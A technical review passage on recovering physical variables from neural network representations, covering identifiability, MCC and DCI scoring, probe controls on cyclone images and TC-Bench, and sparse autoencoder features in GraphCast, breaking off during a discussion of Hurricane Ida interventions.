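Independent component analysis separates independent signals from mixtures of them, such as voices recorded by several microphones. When the mixing is linear and the signals are not normally distributed, independence is enough to recover them. For instance, two independent uniform quantities fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are no longer independent. Satellite images are not linear mixtures of physical quantities. When the mixing can be any nonlinear function, independence alone is provably not enough to recover the signals, so nonlinear independent component analysis relies on extra information.

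One way to resolve the ambiguity is to use the order of observations in time. Suppose that pressure p has a correlation of 0.9 between one image and the next, and width w a correlation of 0.5. Then u in one image has a correlation of (0.5 − 0.9)/2 = −0.2 with v in the next, while p is still independent of the next w. A learner that requires its coordinates to be independent across time can therefore reject u and v. If pressure and width had the same correlation between images, u would be uncorrelated with the next v and the ambiguity would return. *DSReg* (2026) describes a similar limit for LeJEPA, a recent method that trains an encoder to give related observations similar representations. When the latent factors are normally distributed, LeJEPA identifies them only up to a rotation.

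Labels resolve the ambiguity more directly. In the storm example, exact pressures for two storms are generally enough to find p as a weighted sum of u and v. A real representation has more coordinates, so it needs more labels, though weaker labels, such as which of two storms is stronger, can also help. Pressure labels still don't identify which coordinate is the width.

Data from several environments can also separate the quantities. Suppose that in another ocean the standard deviation of pressure is twice as large, while width varies as before. In that ocean, u and v have a correlation of −0.6, but p and w remain uncorrelated. The comparison works because only one quantity's distribution changed. If both standard deviations had doubled, the rotated description would still fit just as well.

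Causal representation learning extends this idea to quantities that influence one another, as low pressure drives wind. It aims to recover both the quantities and the graph of which causes which. An intervention changes the mechanism that sets one quantity and leaves the other mechanisms intact. Acartürk and colleagues set out the conditions behind the strongest general guarantees of recovery. Each intervention must act on exactly one quantity and cut it off from its usual causes, and every quantity needs two sufficiently different interventions. The samples must be independent, and the researcher must know how many quantities there are.

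A biologist who can switch off single genes may come fairly close to this, but a meteorologist can't set a cyclone's pressure and must hope that differences between oceans or seasons act like interventions. Acartürk and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for interventions that act on several quantities at once. If the interventions vary enough, and the affected group includes all the causes of its members, a method can recover the group as a block without separating its members. For a storm, it might find two coordinates that together encode pressure and wind. Their experiment suggests that the approach can retain much of the information about such a block when other assumptions fail, but they tested it only on a simulated robot.

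### Scoring a match

To test these methods, researchers usually generate data from known quantities and score how well a method recovers them. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true quantity zᵢ with a different learned coordinate ẑ, chooses the pairing π with the highest total, and averages the absolute correlations:

MCC = (1/d) · max over π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

In the storm example, every correlation between an original quantity and a rotated coordinate has a magnitude of 0.71, so either pairing gives an MCC of 0.71. This sounds like a respectable score, but it is the lowest that any rotation of two such quantities can produce.

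DCI disentanglement, part of a framework that also scores completeness and informativeness, measures how close each coordinate comes to mattering for only one true quantity. A researcher trains a model to predict each quantity from all the coordinates and records how important each coordinate is for each prediction. The researcher then scales each coordinate's importances into shares that add up to 1. The coordinate's score is 1 minus the entropy of those shares, with the entropy scaled so that an even split scores 0 and a coordinate that matters for only one quantity scores 1. The overall score is the average of the coordinates' scores, weighted by each coordinate's total importance.

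| Coordinates | R² of the best linear function of both | MCC | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and w, in either order and on any linear scale | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u and v | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| p³ and w³ | 0.6 | 0.77 | 1 |

The MCC is nearly the same for a complete mixture as for two perfectly separated coordinates on a curved scale. Using rank correlations instead gives 0.69 for the mixture and 1 for the separated coordinates.

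Correlation between the physical quantities also raises the MCC. The mixed coordinates 2p + w and p + 2w have an MCC of 0.89 if p and w are independent, and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. Pressure and wind in a cyclone are strongly correlated, so a high MCC would be weak evidence that a network separates them. Joshi and colleagues also found that the MCC stays at 1 when a representation omits nine of ten quantities, because it scores only the matched pairs. They consider the MCC unreliable when the number of coordinates exceeds about a tenth of the number of examples, since some coordinates will then match by chance. The typhoon network has 512 coordinates, so by this rule it would need at least 5,000 labelled images.

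R² can be similarly misleading when quantities are correlated. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated data to isolate one of three causally related quantities. Its representation had an R² of 0.998 with that quantity, but also 0.75 and 0.80 with the other two. When they deliberately mixed the other two into the representation, R² with the intended quantity was still 0.94. They propose testing whether a coordinate still depends on another quantity after controlling for the intended one. This test clearly separated the clean representation from the contaminated one.

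Reporting both MCC and R² at least shows whether information is missing or only mixed across coordinates. On simulated images and videos, *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) reports an MCC of 0.36 and an R² of 0.92 for a contrastive method, which learns by telling matching examples from non-matching ones. As with u and v, the information was present but the coordinates did not separate it. The true quantities are unknown in most scientific data, so researchers sometimes compute the MCC between two training runs of the same method instead, a practice described in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025). However, two runs may agree on coordinates that correspond to nothing a scientist would recognise.

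### Tests on real systems

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested published methods on a real apparatus with known controls. It is a tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, a camera, several light sensors and two rotating polarising filters. The researchers set the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The optics are simple. Pixel brightness is nearly proportional to the light setting until the camera overexposes, and the fraction of light that passes through the filters varies with the squared cosine of the angle between them. An ordinary network trained with labels recovered all five controls from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

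The researchers tested a contrastive method that uses interventions on each quantity. They gave it 60,000 images that followed its assumptions about causes and interventions, and its MCC was 0.285. On images from a noise-free simulator with the same controls, its MCC was 0.891. Noise probably explains the difference, because the method assumes that the same controls always produce the same image, but the real light source flickers and the sensors add errors.

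A second method looks for what two sets of measurements have in common. It recovered the colours from the camera and the light sensors, but it missed the filter angles when the researchers paired the camera with a sensor that measures an angle almost directly. A third, CITRIS, learns from sequences and a record of which control the researchers changed at each step. The average R² between each control and the coordinates assigned to it was 0.09. Both methods did about as badly on the simulated data, so noise does not explain their failures.

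Gamella and colleagues chose the causal relations among the controls, so they tested only the step from quantities to measurements. They also can't rule out that the second and third methods would have worked with a different network design or more data. Still, if a method fails on five known controls in a box, a meteorologist has little reason to expect it to recover the variables of a cyclone.

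Later evidence from real data is thin, and the main example concerns a single labelled variable. Yao, Huang and colleagues used videos of ants in groups of three, from an experiment that randomly exposed some ants to a pathogen to test whether it changed how much they groomed. They examined 2,400 models that classify video frames as grooming or not. Among those with accuracy above 80%, the models that passed the dependence test estimated the effect of exposure with significantly smaller errors. Two classifiers with similar accuracy can therefore differ in whether a biologist can use their outputs to estimate a causal effect. But these models learned grooming from labels, so the result doesn't show that a method can discover such a variable without them.

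Known causal factors are hard to obtain outside a laboratory, so much of the newer work relies on simulation. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides simulated scenes for comparing methods. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) addresses noise that depends on the latent factors and reports better recovery than earlier methods, mainly on synthetic data. This kind of noise also occurs in the light tunnel, where the filter angles affect how noisy the image is.

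### More than one valid set of variables

All of these scores assume a list of correct quantities, but a science often has several valid lists. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a resistor with temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Resistance depends on temperature, and V = IR, so only two of the four can vary freely. A network that encodes temperature and current has enough information to compute the other two, as does one that encodes resistance and voltage. A linear test for current would give the second network a lower score, because I = V/R is not a weighted sum of V and R. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right set depends on the task and cannot be identified from the representation alone.

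The same system can also be described at different levels. Gambhir and colleagues point out that the basic physics of a cosmological simulation built on Newtonian gravity is fully explained, yet astronomers need other variables to explain the shapes of the galaxies it produces. Planetary orbits can be expressed in Kepler's variables, which describe the ellipse, or in Newton's, which include the force, so a network that doesn't represent one set may still represent the other.

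The 45-degree rotation is also useful in physics. Physicists often describe two identical pendulums joined by a weak spring by the sum and difference of their angles, which is the same change of coordinates as from p and w to u and v, up to a sign. The sum and difference each oscillate at a steady frequency, while the swings of the individual pendulums grow and shrink as energy passes between them. A method that relies on time structure would tend to find the sum and difference, whereas one that relies on interventions, with an experimenter pushing one pendulum at a time, would tend to find the individual angles.

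## Reading known quantities out of a representation with probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a known quantity from another model's representation. If it succeeds on new cases, the representation contains the quantity in a form that the probe can extract. Probing takes little compute and works on any network whose internal values can be accessed. Many claims that a scientific model "encodes" something rely on probing.

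### The procedure

Suppose meteorologists want to know whether an image network trained on everyday photographs represents a storm's central pressure. They first freeze the network's parameters so that it can't learn about pressure during the test. They then run satellite images of storms through it and store each representation z with the storm's central pressure y, taken from a storm catalogue.

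Researchers then divide the data into a training set and a test set. All images of a storm have to go in the same set. Two images taken three hours apart look almost the same, and the storm's pressure has barely changed, so if they are split between the sets, a probe can score well just by recognising the storm. Medical data are split by patient, and often by hospital, because scanners differ. For a monsoon model, Anirudh, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026), in *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm*, split the data by year, with training data up to 2017 and test data from 2018 to 2025.

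The team then fits a linear map on the training storms:

ŷ = w·z + b

Here ŷ is the predicted pressure, w a list of weights (one per coordinate of z) and b a constant. With hundreds of weights, the map can easily fit accidents of the training data. Ridge regression limits this by choosing w and b to minimise

Σ(y − w·z − b)² + α‖w‖²

where α sets how heavily large weights count against the fit. The team picks α by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the training data and checking on the rest. Finally, they score the probe on the held-out storms, using R² or the error in hPa.

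The map is linear because a more flexible probe might learn to compute the quantity itself instead of reading it from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. Each word kept its label wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. Adding a hidden layer raised the real score only to 97.3% but the control score to 92.8%, so the extra layer mainly added capacity to memorise.

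A linear probe can miss a quantity that a network encodes nonlinearly, so researchers often run a nonlinear probe as a check. Anirudh and colleagues found that linear probes recovered the monsoon model's five input variables with R² between 0.67 and 0.85, and that nonlinear probes raised R² by at most 0.02.

### An untrained network

A high probe score may not be a result of training. A wide network with random parameters computes hundreds of different functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth quantity. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated data with two underlying quantities, and a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide. The usual control is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and attribute only the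 difference in scores to training.

This difference is sometimes close to zero. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained network that designs molecules and 0.581 on an untrained one. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so training had clearly changed it, but the probes could not detect what it had learned. According to *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026), untrained vision transformers, a common type of image network, did about as well as pretrained ones on one microscopy benchmark. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that a probe on an untrained network's output can identify where a brain scan was made. A probe for a disease could therefore score well by identifying the site if some sites scan more patients with the disease than others.

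The score of an untrained control depends on which untrained copy is used and on the penalty α. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested six models of brain-wave recordings on sleep staging, and untrained copies of three of them matched or beat the pretrained versions. But two untrained copies of the same model differed by 0.03 on average and by as much as 0.115, so a single copy is an unreliable baseline. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, a large image network trained without labels, for the positions of figures in drawn scenes. With the same fixed penalty, R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained one. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the untrained score to 0.66.

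Anirudh and colleagues' best evidence comes from rainfall, which their model never received in pretraining. A probe predicted the next week's rainfall with an R² of 0.174 from the trained model, 0.128 higher than from an untrained copy. The trained model therefore contained some information about future rain, but not much.

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels tests the probe and the data split. If the team reassigns the pressures at random among the training images, the probe should do no better than chance on held-out storms. A score clearly above chance would suggest a leak between the two sets. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) applied this control to its most powerful probe, which judges whether the events in a video are physically plausible. With labels shuffled within matched groups of videos, accuracy fell to about chance.

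Unlike plain shuffling, Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns random labels consistently, so a probe can memorise them. The equivalent for cyclones would be to give each storm one random pressure for all its images. A probe that recognises storms would do well on this task if the team had split the data by image, but no probe could do well if they had split it by storm.

The difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is called selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but there are reasons to be more cautious. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped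 substantially when the probe ran on an untrained network, so this accuracy depends partly on the representation, though the control is meant to isolate the probe's contribution. A control with shuffled labels can't replace one with an untrained network, and *RigidBench* (2026), which tests video generators for the positions and motions of rigid bodies, uses both.

### Correlated quantities

Neither control helps when two real quantities vary together. Let a and b be two quantities, measured in standard deviations from their means, with a correlation of 0.9. The best linear prediction of b from a is 0.9a, which leaves 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the variance unexplained. A linear probe will therefore predict b with an R² of 0.81 from a representation that holds only a. A researcher who probed only for b would probably conclude that the network represents b.

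*Conditional probing* addresses this problem. The researcher fits one probe on *a* alone and another on *a* together with the representation, and counts only the second probe's improvement over the first. In this example there would be no improvement. If the representation also held *b*, R² would rise from 0.81 to 1.

In *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2025) froze Aurora, a weather model trained on broad data so that it can be adapted to many tasks, and trained small networks to predict variables that Aurora had never seen. The correlation between predicted and reference maps was 0.96 for potential evaporation but only 0.42 for runoff, the water that drains off the land. Potential evaporation depends mainly on wind, temperature and pressure, which Aurora was built to predict, whereas runoff also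 depends on soil and snow.

Lehmann and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that Aurora's representation captures physical relationships between variables. A simpler explanation is that their decoders, which are nonlinear and have about 300,000 parameters each, calculate evaporation from the wind, temperature and pressure in the representation. They could do this whether or not Aurora represents evaporation itself. Soil moisture also depends on land processes missing from Aurora, yet its correlation was 0.97. Much of that correlation may come from geography, since a map that shows deserts as dry and rainforests as wet will correlate well with any day's soil moisture.

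### A floor and a ceiling

These controls show that an R² of 0.6 has no fixed meaning. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every score between two reference points. The floor is the R² that simple inputs already achieve, and the ceiling is the best R² possible from everything the network receives. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

share = (R² of probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

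Garg applied this to scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. The target depends on how much a gene's activity really varies between cells and on sequencing depth, a technical property of the measurement. In one dataset, the probe's R² was 0.81, compared with 0.60 from depth alone, and the probe recovered 57% of the gap. In another, its R² was 0.57, compared with 0.13 from depth alone, and the probe recovered 52%. The model had therefore added about the same in both cases, despite the large difference in raw scores.

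Cyclone wind speeds show how high the baseline for a probe can be. In *EarthAlign*, a linear correction of the strongest wind in the input data predicts the recorded wind with an R² of 0.48, so a probe that scored 0.5 would add almost nothing. Probes on the two learned representations reach 0.71 and 0.72.

### Average errors and rare regimes

A probe can pass all these controls and still fail where it matters most, because the score is an average over cases. Take two probes tested on 1,000 storm images, 950 of moderate storms and 50 of intense ones. The numbers are invented:

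| | Error on moderate storms (hPa) | Error on intense storms (hPa) | Average error (hPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 4 | 20 | 4.8 |
| Probe B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Probe A has the better average error but is useless for the storms that kill people. Reporting the error separately for each regime makes this visible, provided the boundaries are set from domain knowledge before anyone looks at the results. The number of independent storms in each regime also matters. If fifty images of intense storms came from only three typhoons, the measured error would be weak evidence of how the probe performs on other intense storms.

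### TC-Bench and structural isomorphism

Yao and colleagues built their cyclone dataset, TC-Bench, for this kind of evaluation. They published it in May 2026 with a definition of what a match between a representation and a physical system requires. A representation z is structurally isomorphic to a system with physical quantities y if

z = Ay + ε_μ(y)

For a cyclone, y is the central pressure and the maximum sustained wind. A is a fixed matrix, the same for moderate and intense storms, that sends different values of y to different values of z, and ε_μ(y) is the remainder in regime μ. Both the remainder and its sensitivity to changes in y must be small on average in every regime.

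If the definition holds, there is a matrix L that undoes A, so that Lz = y + Lε_μ(y). In other words, one linear probe recovers pressure and wind in all regimes, with an error no larger than the remainder multiplied by the size of L. Yao and colleagues derive three tests from this:

- **State.** The probe should recover the pressure from a single image.
- **Change over time.** When the pressure changes between two images, the probe's output should change by the same amount.
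- **Known relations.** Pressures and winds recovered by the probe should obey the physics that connects them.

Passing the tests would not show that z meets the definition, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. The tests require only that a probe can find pressure and wind in z, while the definition requires them to account for nearly everything in it. Kutluozen and colleagues' probe predicted positions from DINOv3's representation with an R² of 0.88, but when they predicted the representation from the positions, the positions explained only 18% of its variance. A general-purpose network has reason to represent much else, so few such networks could satisfy the definition with a small remainder, and the tests are of more practical interest.

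### The cyclone experiment

Cleaning reduced the dataset's 3,928 cyclones to 2,601. The infrared images are three hours apart, and each covers a square about 1,800 km across, centred on the storm. Agencies often report pressure only every six hours, so Yao and colleagues filled the gaps by linear interpolation.

Yao and colleagues froze six families of image network. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 learned to match images with captions, and MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images. For each network, they fitted a ridge probe on about 53,000 samples, balanced between moderate storms (980 hPa and above) and intense ones (below 980 hPa). They kept all images of a storm on the same side of the split.

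In the first test, errors in every family were stable for moderate storms but rose sharply below 980 hPa. Misses of more than one standard deviation of pressure (about 20 hPa across the dataset) also became more common. A more familiar check had not revealed the problem: when Yao and colleagues trained on storms from all agencies but one and tested on the remaining agency, the results looked good. Changing the agency changes the ocean and the reporting conventions, but most of the test storms are still moderate.

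The second test compared the change in the probe's output over three hours with the change in recorded pressure. The mismatch was again stable for moderate storms, grew below 980 hPa and rose sharply below 920 hPa. In one example, the clouds expanded and the predicted pressure changed by more than 30 hPa while the recorded pressure stayed the same.

The third test uses the fact that, at the same central pressure, storms closer to the equator have stronger winds. Yao and colleagues compared storms below 15 degrees of latitude with storms above 25 degrees at similar pressures. They measured the violation as the gap between the predicted and recorded differences in wind, as a share of the recorded difference. It was about 20% for moderate storms and 55% for intense ones. In intense storms, the recorded difference was about 15 knots, while the probe predicted a difference of roughly 7 knots in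 the same direction.

The second and third tests provide less independent evidence than they seem to. If e = y − Lz is the probe's error on one image, the error in a predicted change is the later e minus the earlier e, so larger errors on individual images usually mean larger errors in the changes. The second test is still useful, because a probe that is always 15 hPa too high passes it and one whose error varies from image to image fails, but it doesn't reveal a separate fault. The third test has a similar weakness, because a probe fitted to a noisy signal pulls its predictions towards the average, which shrinks the differences between groups of storms even if the network represents the physics correctly.

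For forecast models, Chalumeau and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking wind and pressure separately before comparing how they vary together. A similar step on TC-Bench would help show whether the image networks distort the relationship or only understate its strength.

### Are the networks at fault, or the images?

Yao and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on visual cues that are no longer useful in intense storms. Once a storm has a clear eye, a further drop in pressure changes its appearance very little, so storms at 905 and 915 hPa can look nearly identical. However, images of intense storms may also contain less information about pressure, in which case no network could estimate it accurately from them.

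Garg's experiments show that a probe's score can fall because the data became less informative, even when the representation is as good as before. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several simulated studies, a task for which the best possible score is known exactly. When the data became noisier, the probe's R² for one key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about 80% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

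The best achievable accuracy in predicting a cyclone's pressure from images is unknown, so Yao and colleagues estimated it by training a ResNet-18 from scratch on the task. They also tried nonlinear probes on DINOv3, the best of the frozen networks, and linear probes on three networks pretrained on video. The errors below are average absolute errors in standard deviations of pressure. If pressures were normally distributed, always guessing the average would give an error of about 0.8.

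| Network and probe | Moderate storms | Intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, two-layer probe | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| DINOv3, small transformer as probe | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| VideoMAE, linear probe | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| X-CLIP, linear probe | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| V-JEPA2, linear probe | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-18 trained from scratch | not reported | 0.4 |

Neither nonlinear probe closed the gap between the regimes, which rules out the explanation that DINOv3 encodes the pressure of intense storms along a curve. If it did, a flexible probe should have closed the gap.

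The results from the ResNet trained from scratch partly support Yao and colleagues. It made smaller errors on intense storms than any probe on the frozen still-image networks, so the images contain pressure information that those probes did not recover. But the errors are not directly comparable, because Yao and colleagues divided the ResNet's error by the standard deviation of its own test set, which contained only intense storms, and the other errors by the standard deviation of all storms. The standard deviation for intense storms is probably smaller, so the ResNet's advantage in hPa may be larger than the normalized errors suggest.

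A bigger problem is that the ResNet's error on moderate storms is missing. If its error also rose steeply from moderate to intense storms, much of the rise in the frozen networks' errors would come from the difficulty of the task. That seems likely, because the ResNet-18 trained on typhoon images also made its largest errors on the strongest storms. Two of the video networks are frozen too, yet their errors on intense storms are below 0.4. This may be because they take several frames as input while the ResNet takes one, but evidently not all frozen networks do poorly on intense storms.

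Pressure also spans a wider range among intense storms (872 to 980 hPa in this dataset) than among moderate ones (980 to 1024 hPa). A probe that could only tell the two regimes apart, and guessed the average of each, would therefore probably make larger errors on intense storms too. The errors in the table are 1.2 to 1.8 times as large for intense storms, but without the standard deviation of pressure within each regime, we can't tell whether the networks explain a smaller share of the variation among them. For someone planning an evacuation, the larger error in hPa is what matters, whether or not the representation is the cause.

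Yao and colleagues' other main evidence is geometric. They measured the effective dimensionality of DINOv3's representation among storms of similar pressure:

d = (Σλᵢ)² ÷ Σλᵢ²

Here the λᵢ are the variances along the representation's principal directions. Four directions with equal variance give d = 4. If one has a variance of 10 and the other three each have a variance of 1, d is 169/103, or about 1.6. In intense storms, d fell by about 60%, and the average distance between representations also shrank. Yao and colleagues describe this as a collapse that erases physical differences.

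The fall in effective dimensionality shows that DINOv3 represents intense storms as more alike, but intense storms do look more alike. A low dimensionality also doesn't mean that pressure is missing, because a representation that satisfied the definition exactly would contain only pressure and wind, and so have an effective dimensionality of at most 2. Another result is more informative. DINOv3's direction of greatest variance follows pressure in moderate storms and largely stops doing so in intense ones, although a weaker direction may still follow it.

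On balance, the study makes a good case that linear probes on frozen still-image networks perform poorly on intense cyclones, and that average scores hide this. It makes a weaker case that the representations, rather than the images, cause most of the decline. Reporting the from-scratch network's errors in both regimes, in hPa, would do much to settle the question.

### From passing the tests to predicting interventions

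Yao and colleagues also prove a theorem about interventions. Suppose something sets a storm's pressure and wind to new values y* at time t*, and the storm then develops naturally until time t. If a representation passes the first two tests with errors of at most ε_stat and ε_dyn, the change that the probe reads from the representation differs from the real change by at most

ε_stat + ε_dyn × (t − t*)

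The bound holds because the probe may start with an error of ε_stat, and its reading then changes at a rate that differs from the true rate by at most ε_dyn. These differences add up over time. If, for illustration, ε_stat is 5 hPa and ε_dyn is 0.5 hPa per hour, the bound after 24 hours is 5 + 0.5 × 24 = 17 hPa.

The assumptions are strong. Pressure and wind must determine the image, so that two storms with the same values look the same. Their current values must also determine their future values within a regime, though real storms also respond to sea temperature and to winds higher in the atmosphere. The quantities must stay within a bounded range and change at a bounded rate, which is reasonable for a cyclone. The intervention must produce a physically possible state.

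Another problem is that the tests bound only the average error over many storms, while the proof requires the bound to hold at every moment along the altered storm's path. An intervention may well push a storm into a rare state, where the error can be far above average. The theorem therefore supports a conclusion about interventions only if the errors are small everywhere, which no test on a finite sample can guarantee.

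Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem implies only that a probe would track a storm as new images arrive. It does not imply that the network could forecast the storm, or that changing the representation would change a forecast correctly.

### What a probe leaves open

A probe can accurately read out information that the network never uses. Suppose a network computes its output as a weighted sum c·z, and a probe finds pressure along some direction in z. If moving z along that direction leaves c·z unchanged, the pressure found there has no effect on the output, no matter how accurate the probe is. Garg notes that several studies have found such unused information in practice. Only intervening on the representation can show that a network uses a quantity.

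Probes are also limited to quantities that somebody has thought of and measured, and their accuracy can depend on how those quantities are expressed. Othello-GPT is a network trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs to the player's colour. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was 74% accurate. Garg found that recording who placed each disc and ignoring all flips gives 80%. By that test, the network does not represent the board linearly. But when other researchers used a linear probe to classify each square as belonging to the player about to move, the opponent or nobody, it was 99% accurate, because the network represents the board relative to the player whose turn it is.

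The same choice arises between force and ellipse in planetary orbits. For a cyclone, nobody can list every variable that a network might use, so the network may represent other physical variables even if a probe for pressure fails. Finding unlisted variables requires methods that extract features without labels.

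## Finding physical features with sparse autoencoders and testing them by intervention

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that extracts candidate variables from a representation without using labels. It rewrites the representation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. A feature is one of these directions, together with its strength on a given input. Researchers compare the features with maps, catalogues and measurements only after training the autoencoder.

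The method became popular in research on language models, where single coordinates are hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has coordinates, so their directions must overlap.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates overlapping directions

Suppose a layer with only two coordinates represents three kinds of weather event, along directions 120 degrees apart:

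a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first coordinate is negative for both b and c, so it doesn't distinguish them. But if only one event happens at a time, the vector (−1, 1.73) can only be b at strength 2. An autoencoder with three features recovers this by measuring how far the vector extends along each direction, which gives −1 for a, 2 for b and −1 for c. It keeps the largest value and multiplies it by the direction b, which reproduces the vector. The method fails when events of different kinds happen together. With a and b both at strength 1, the vector extends only 0.5 along each of them, and an autoencoder that keeps one value misses the other event.

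MacMillan and Ouellette applied the same idea to the 512 numbers that GraphCast holds at each of its 40,962 points around the globe. They ran GraphCast for a single six-hour step from ERA5 data at six-hour intervals over 40 years, and recorded the numbers at the eighth of its 16 layers. This gave them 2.39 billion lists of 512 numbers. If v is one such list, the autoencoder computes

α = TopK(W_enc(v − b))

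v̂ = W_dec α + b

The matrix W_enc turns the 512 numbers into 4,096 values, one for each feature. TopK keeps the 32 largest values and sets the others to zero. The matrix W_dec holds a direction of length 1 for each feature, and v̂ is the sum of the 32 selected directions, weighted by their values, plus a constant vector b. Training adjusts the matrices and b to bring v̂ as close as possible to v. An extra term in the training objective brings back features that have stopped appearing among the 32.

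Keeping only 32 values means assuming that few things happen in any one place. This assumption can resolve the 45-degree ambiguity between the pair p and w and the pair u and v. Suppose p and w were the strengths of two rare events that never occur together. An event of the first kind with strength 1 would be (1, 0) in terms of p and w, but (0.71, −0.71) in terms of u and v. The first description needs one active feature and the second needs two, so training an autoencoder with a limit on active features will favour the first.

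Central pressure fits this assumption less well, because every place has an air pressure at every moment. Sparse autoencoders should therefore be better at finding events, which are present or absent, than at finding quantities that vary everywhere. The results so far roughly fit this expectation.

### What the features in GraphCast follow

Many of GraphCast's features vary on a daily or yearly cycle. One is active over deserts in the early morning, another over rainforests during the day, and a third follows the belt of heavy rain near the equator.

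Two features follow the extent of sea ice through the year, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic. Sea ice is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers it from the weather. They add that they have shown only a correlation. This is weak evidence, because GraphCast receives the time of year as an input, and anything with a yearly cycle at the poles will correlate with sea ice. A better test would subtract the average yearly cycle from both the feature's activation and the ice extent, then check whether the feature is also unusual in years with unusually little ice.

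To find out which features come from training, MacMillan and Ouellette trained another autoencoder on an untrained GraphCast with random parameters. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data has them. The most active features of the untrained network mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those of the trained network looked more like weather. MacMillan and Ouellette compared the features by eye and did not score how well the untrained network's features detect cyclones.

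Some features of the trained network have no meteorological meaning. GraphCast's points form a mesh, which its developers built by repeatedly dividing the faces of a 20-sided solid, and points from the early divisions have more and longer connections than the rest. Several features are active in patterns that match this mesh. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) finds that such features can nevertheless be important for forecast skill.

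### The cyclone feature

For cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette had labels from an independent dataset in which volunteers and experts had outlined extreme weather on maps. They used the years 2019 to 2021 and fitted a separate small probe to each feature, which predicts from that feature's strength whether a point lies inside a cyclone. Only about one point in 10,000 does, so plain accuracy would be useless: a probe that always answered "no" would be right 99.99% of the time. They used the F1 score instead:

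F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged points that lie in a cyclone, and recall is the share of cyclone points that the probe flags. The best feature reached an F1 of 0.48, the same score that a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.6 would give, for example. The best of GraphCast's own 512 coordinates scored 0.01.

The contrast shows that GraphCast doesn't represent cyclones in a single coordinate, but it's unclear how much the autoencoder adds. A linear probe on all 512 coordinates or a simple threshold on the wind speed in GraphCast's input might also detect cyclones well, but the study doesn't report results for either.

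Results for other kinds of weather were mixed. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, the best single coordinate scored 0.30, and most autoencoders did only somewhat better. For blocking, where a large area of high pressure stays in place for days, no feature scored above 0.1. For cyclones, dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096 features did better than larger ones, perhaps because a larger dictionary splits cyclones into several features, such as one for each ocean.

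### Strengthening and weakening a hurricane

A feature that is active in cyclones might be a by-product that GraphCast's later layers don't use, or it might be a crude detector of spinning air. MacMillan and Ouellette tested the feature's role by changing it while GraphCast was making a forecast.

They multiplied the feature's strength by 1 + γ and left everything else alone, including the part of v that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. In effect, they replaced v with

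v + γ α_f w_f

where w_f is the cyclone feature's direction and α_f its strength at that point. If γ is 0.1, the feature contributes 10% more than it otherwise would. Where the feature is inactive, α_f is zero and nothing changes, so this method can strengthen an existing storm but can't create one elsewhere.

MacMillan and Ouellette used Hurricane Ida as their main test case, starting the forecasts on 28 August 2021, as the storm began to intensify rapidly. Each forecast covered ten days in 40 steps, and they applied the change at every step, with γ at −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5. Higher values of γ consistently produced stronger winds and lower central pressure. The storm followed roughly the same path in all the forecasts except the one with γ at 0.5, and weakened after landfall as usual. Other cyclones responded in a similar way.

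At 0.5, the storm grew without limit and became physically impossible. This is likely because each step amplifies the feature, which strengthens the storm, and the stronger storm then activates the feature more at the next step.

For the other settings, MacMillan and Ouellette checked whether the altered forecasts still obeyed known physics. One check was conservation of mass:

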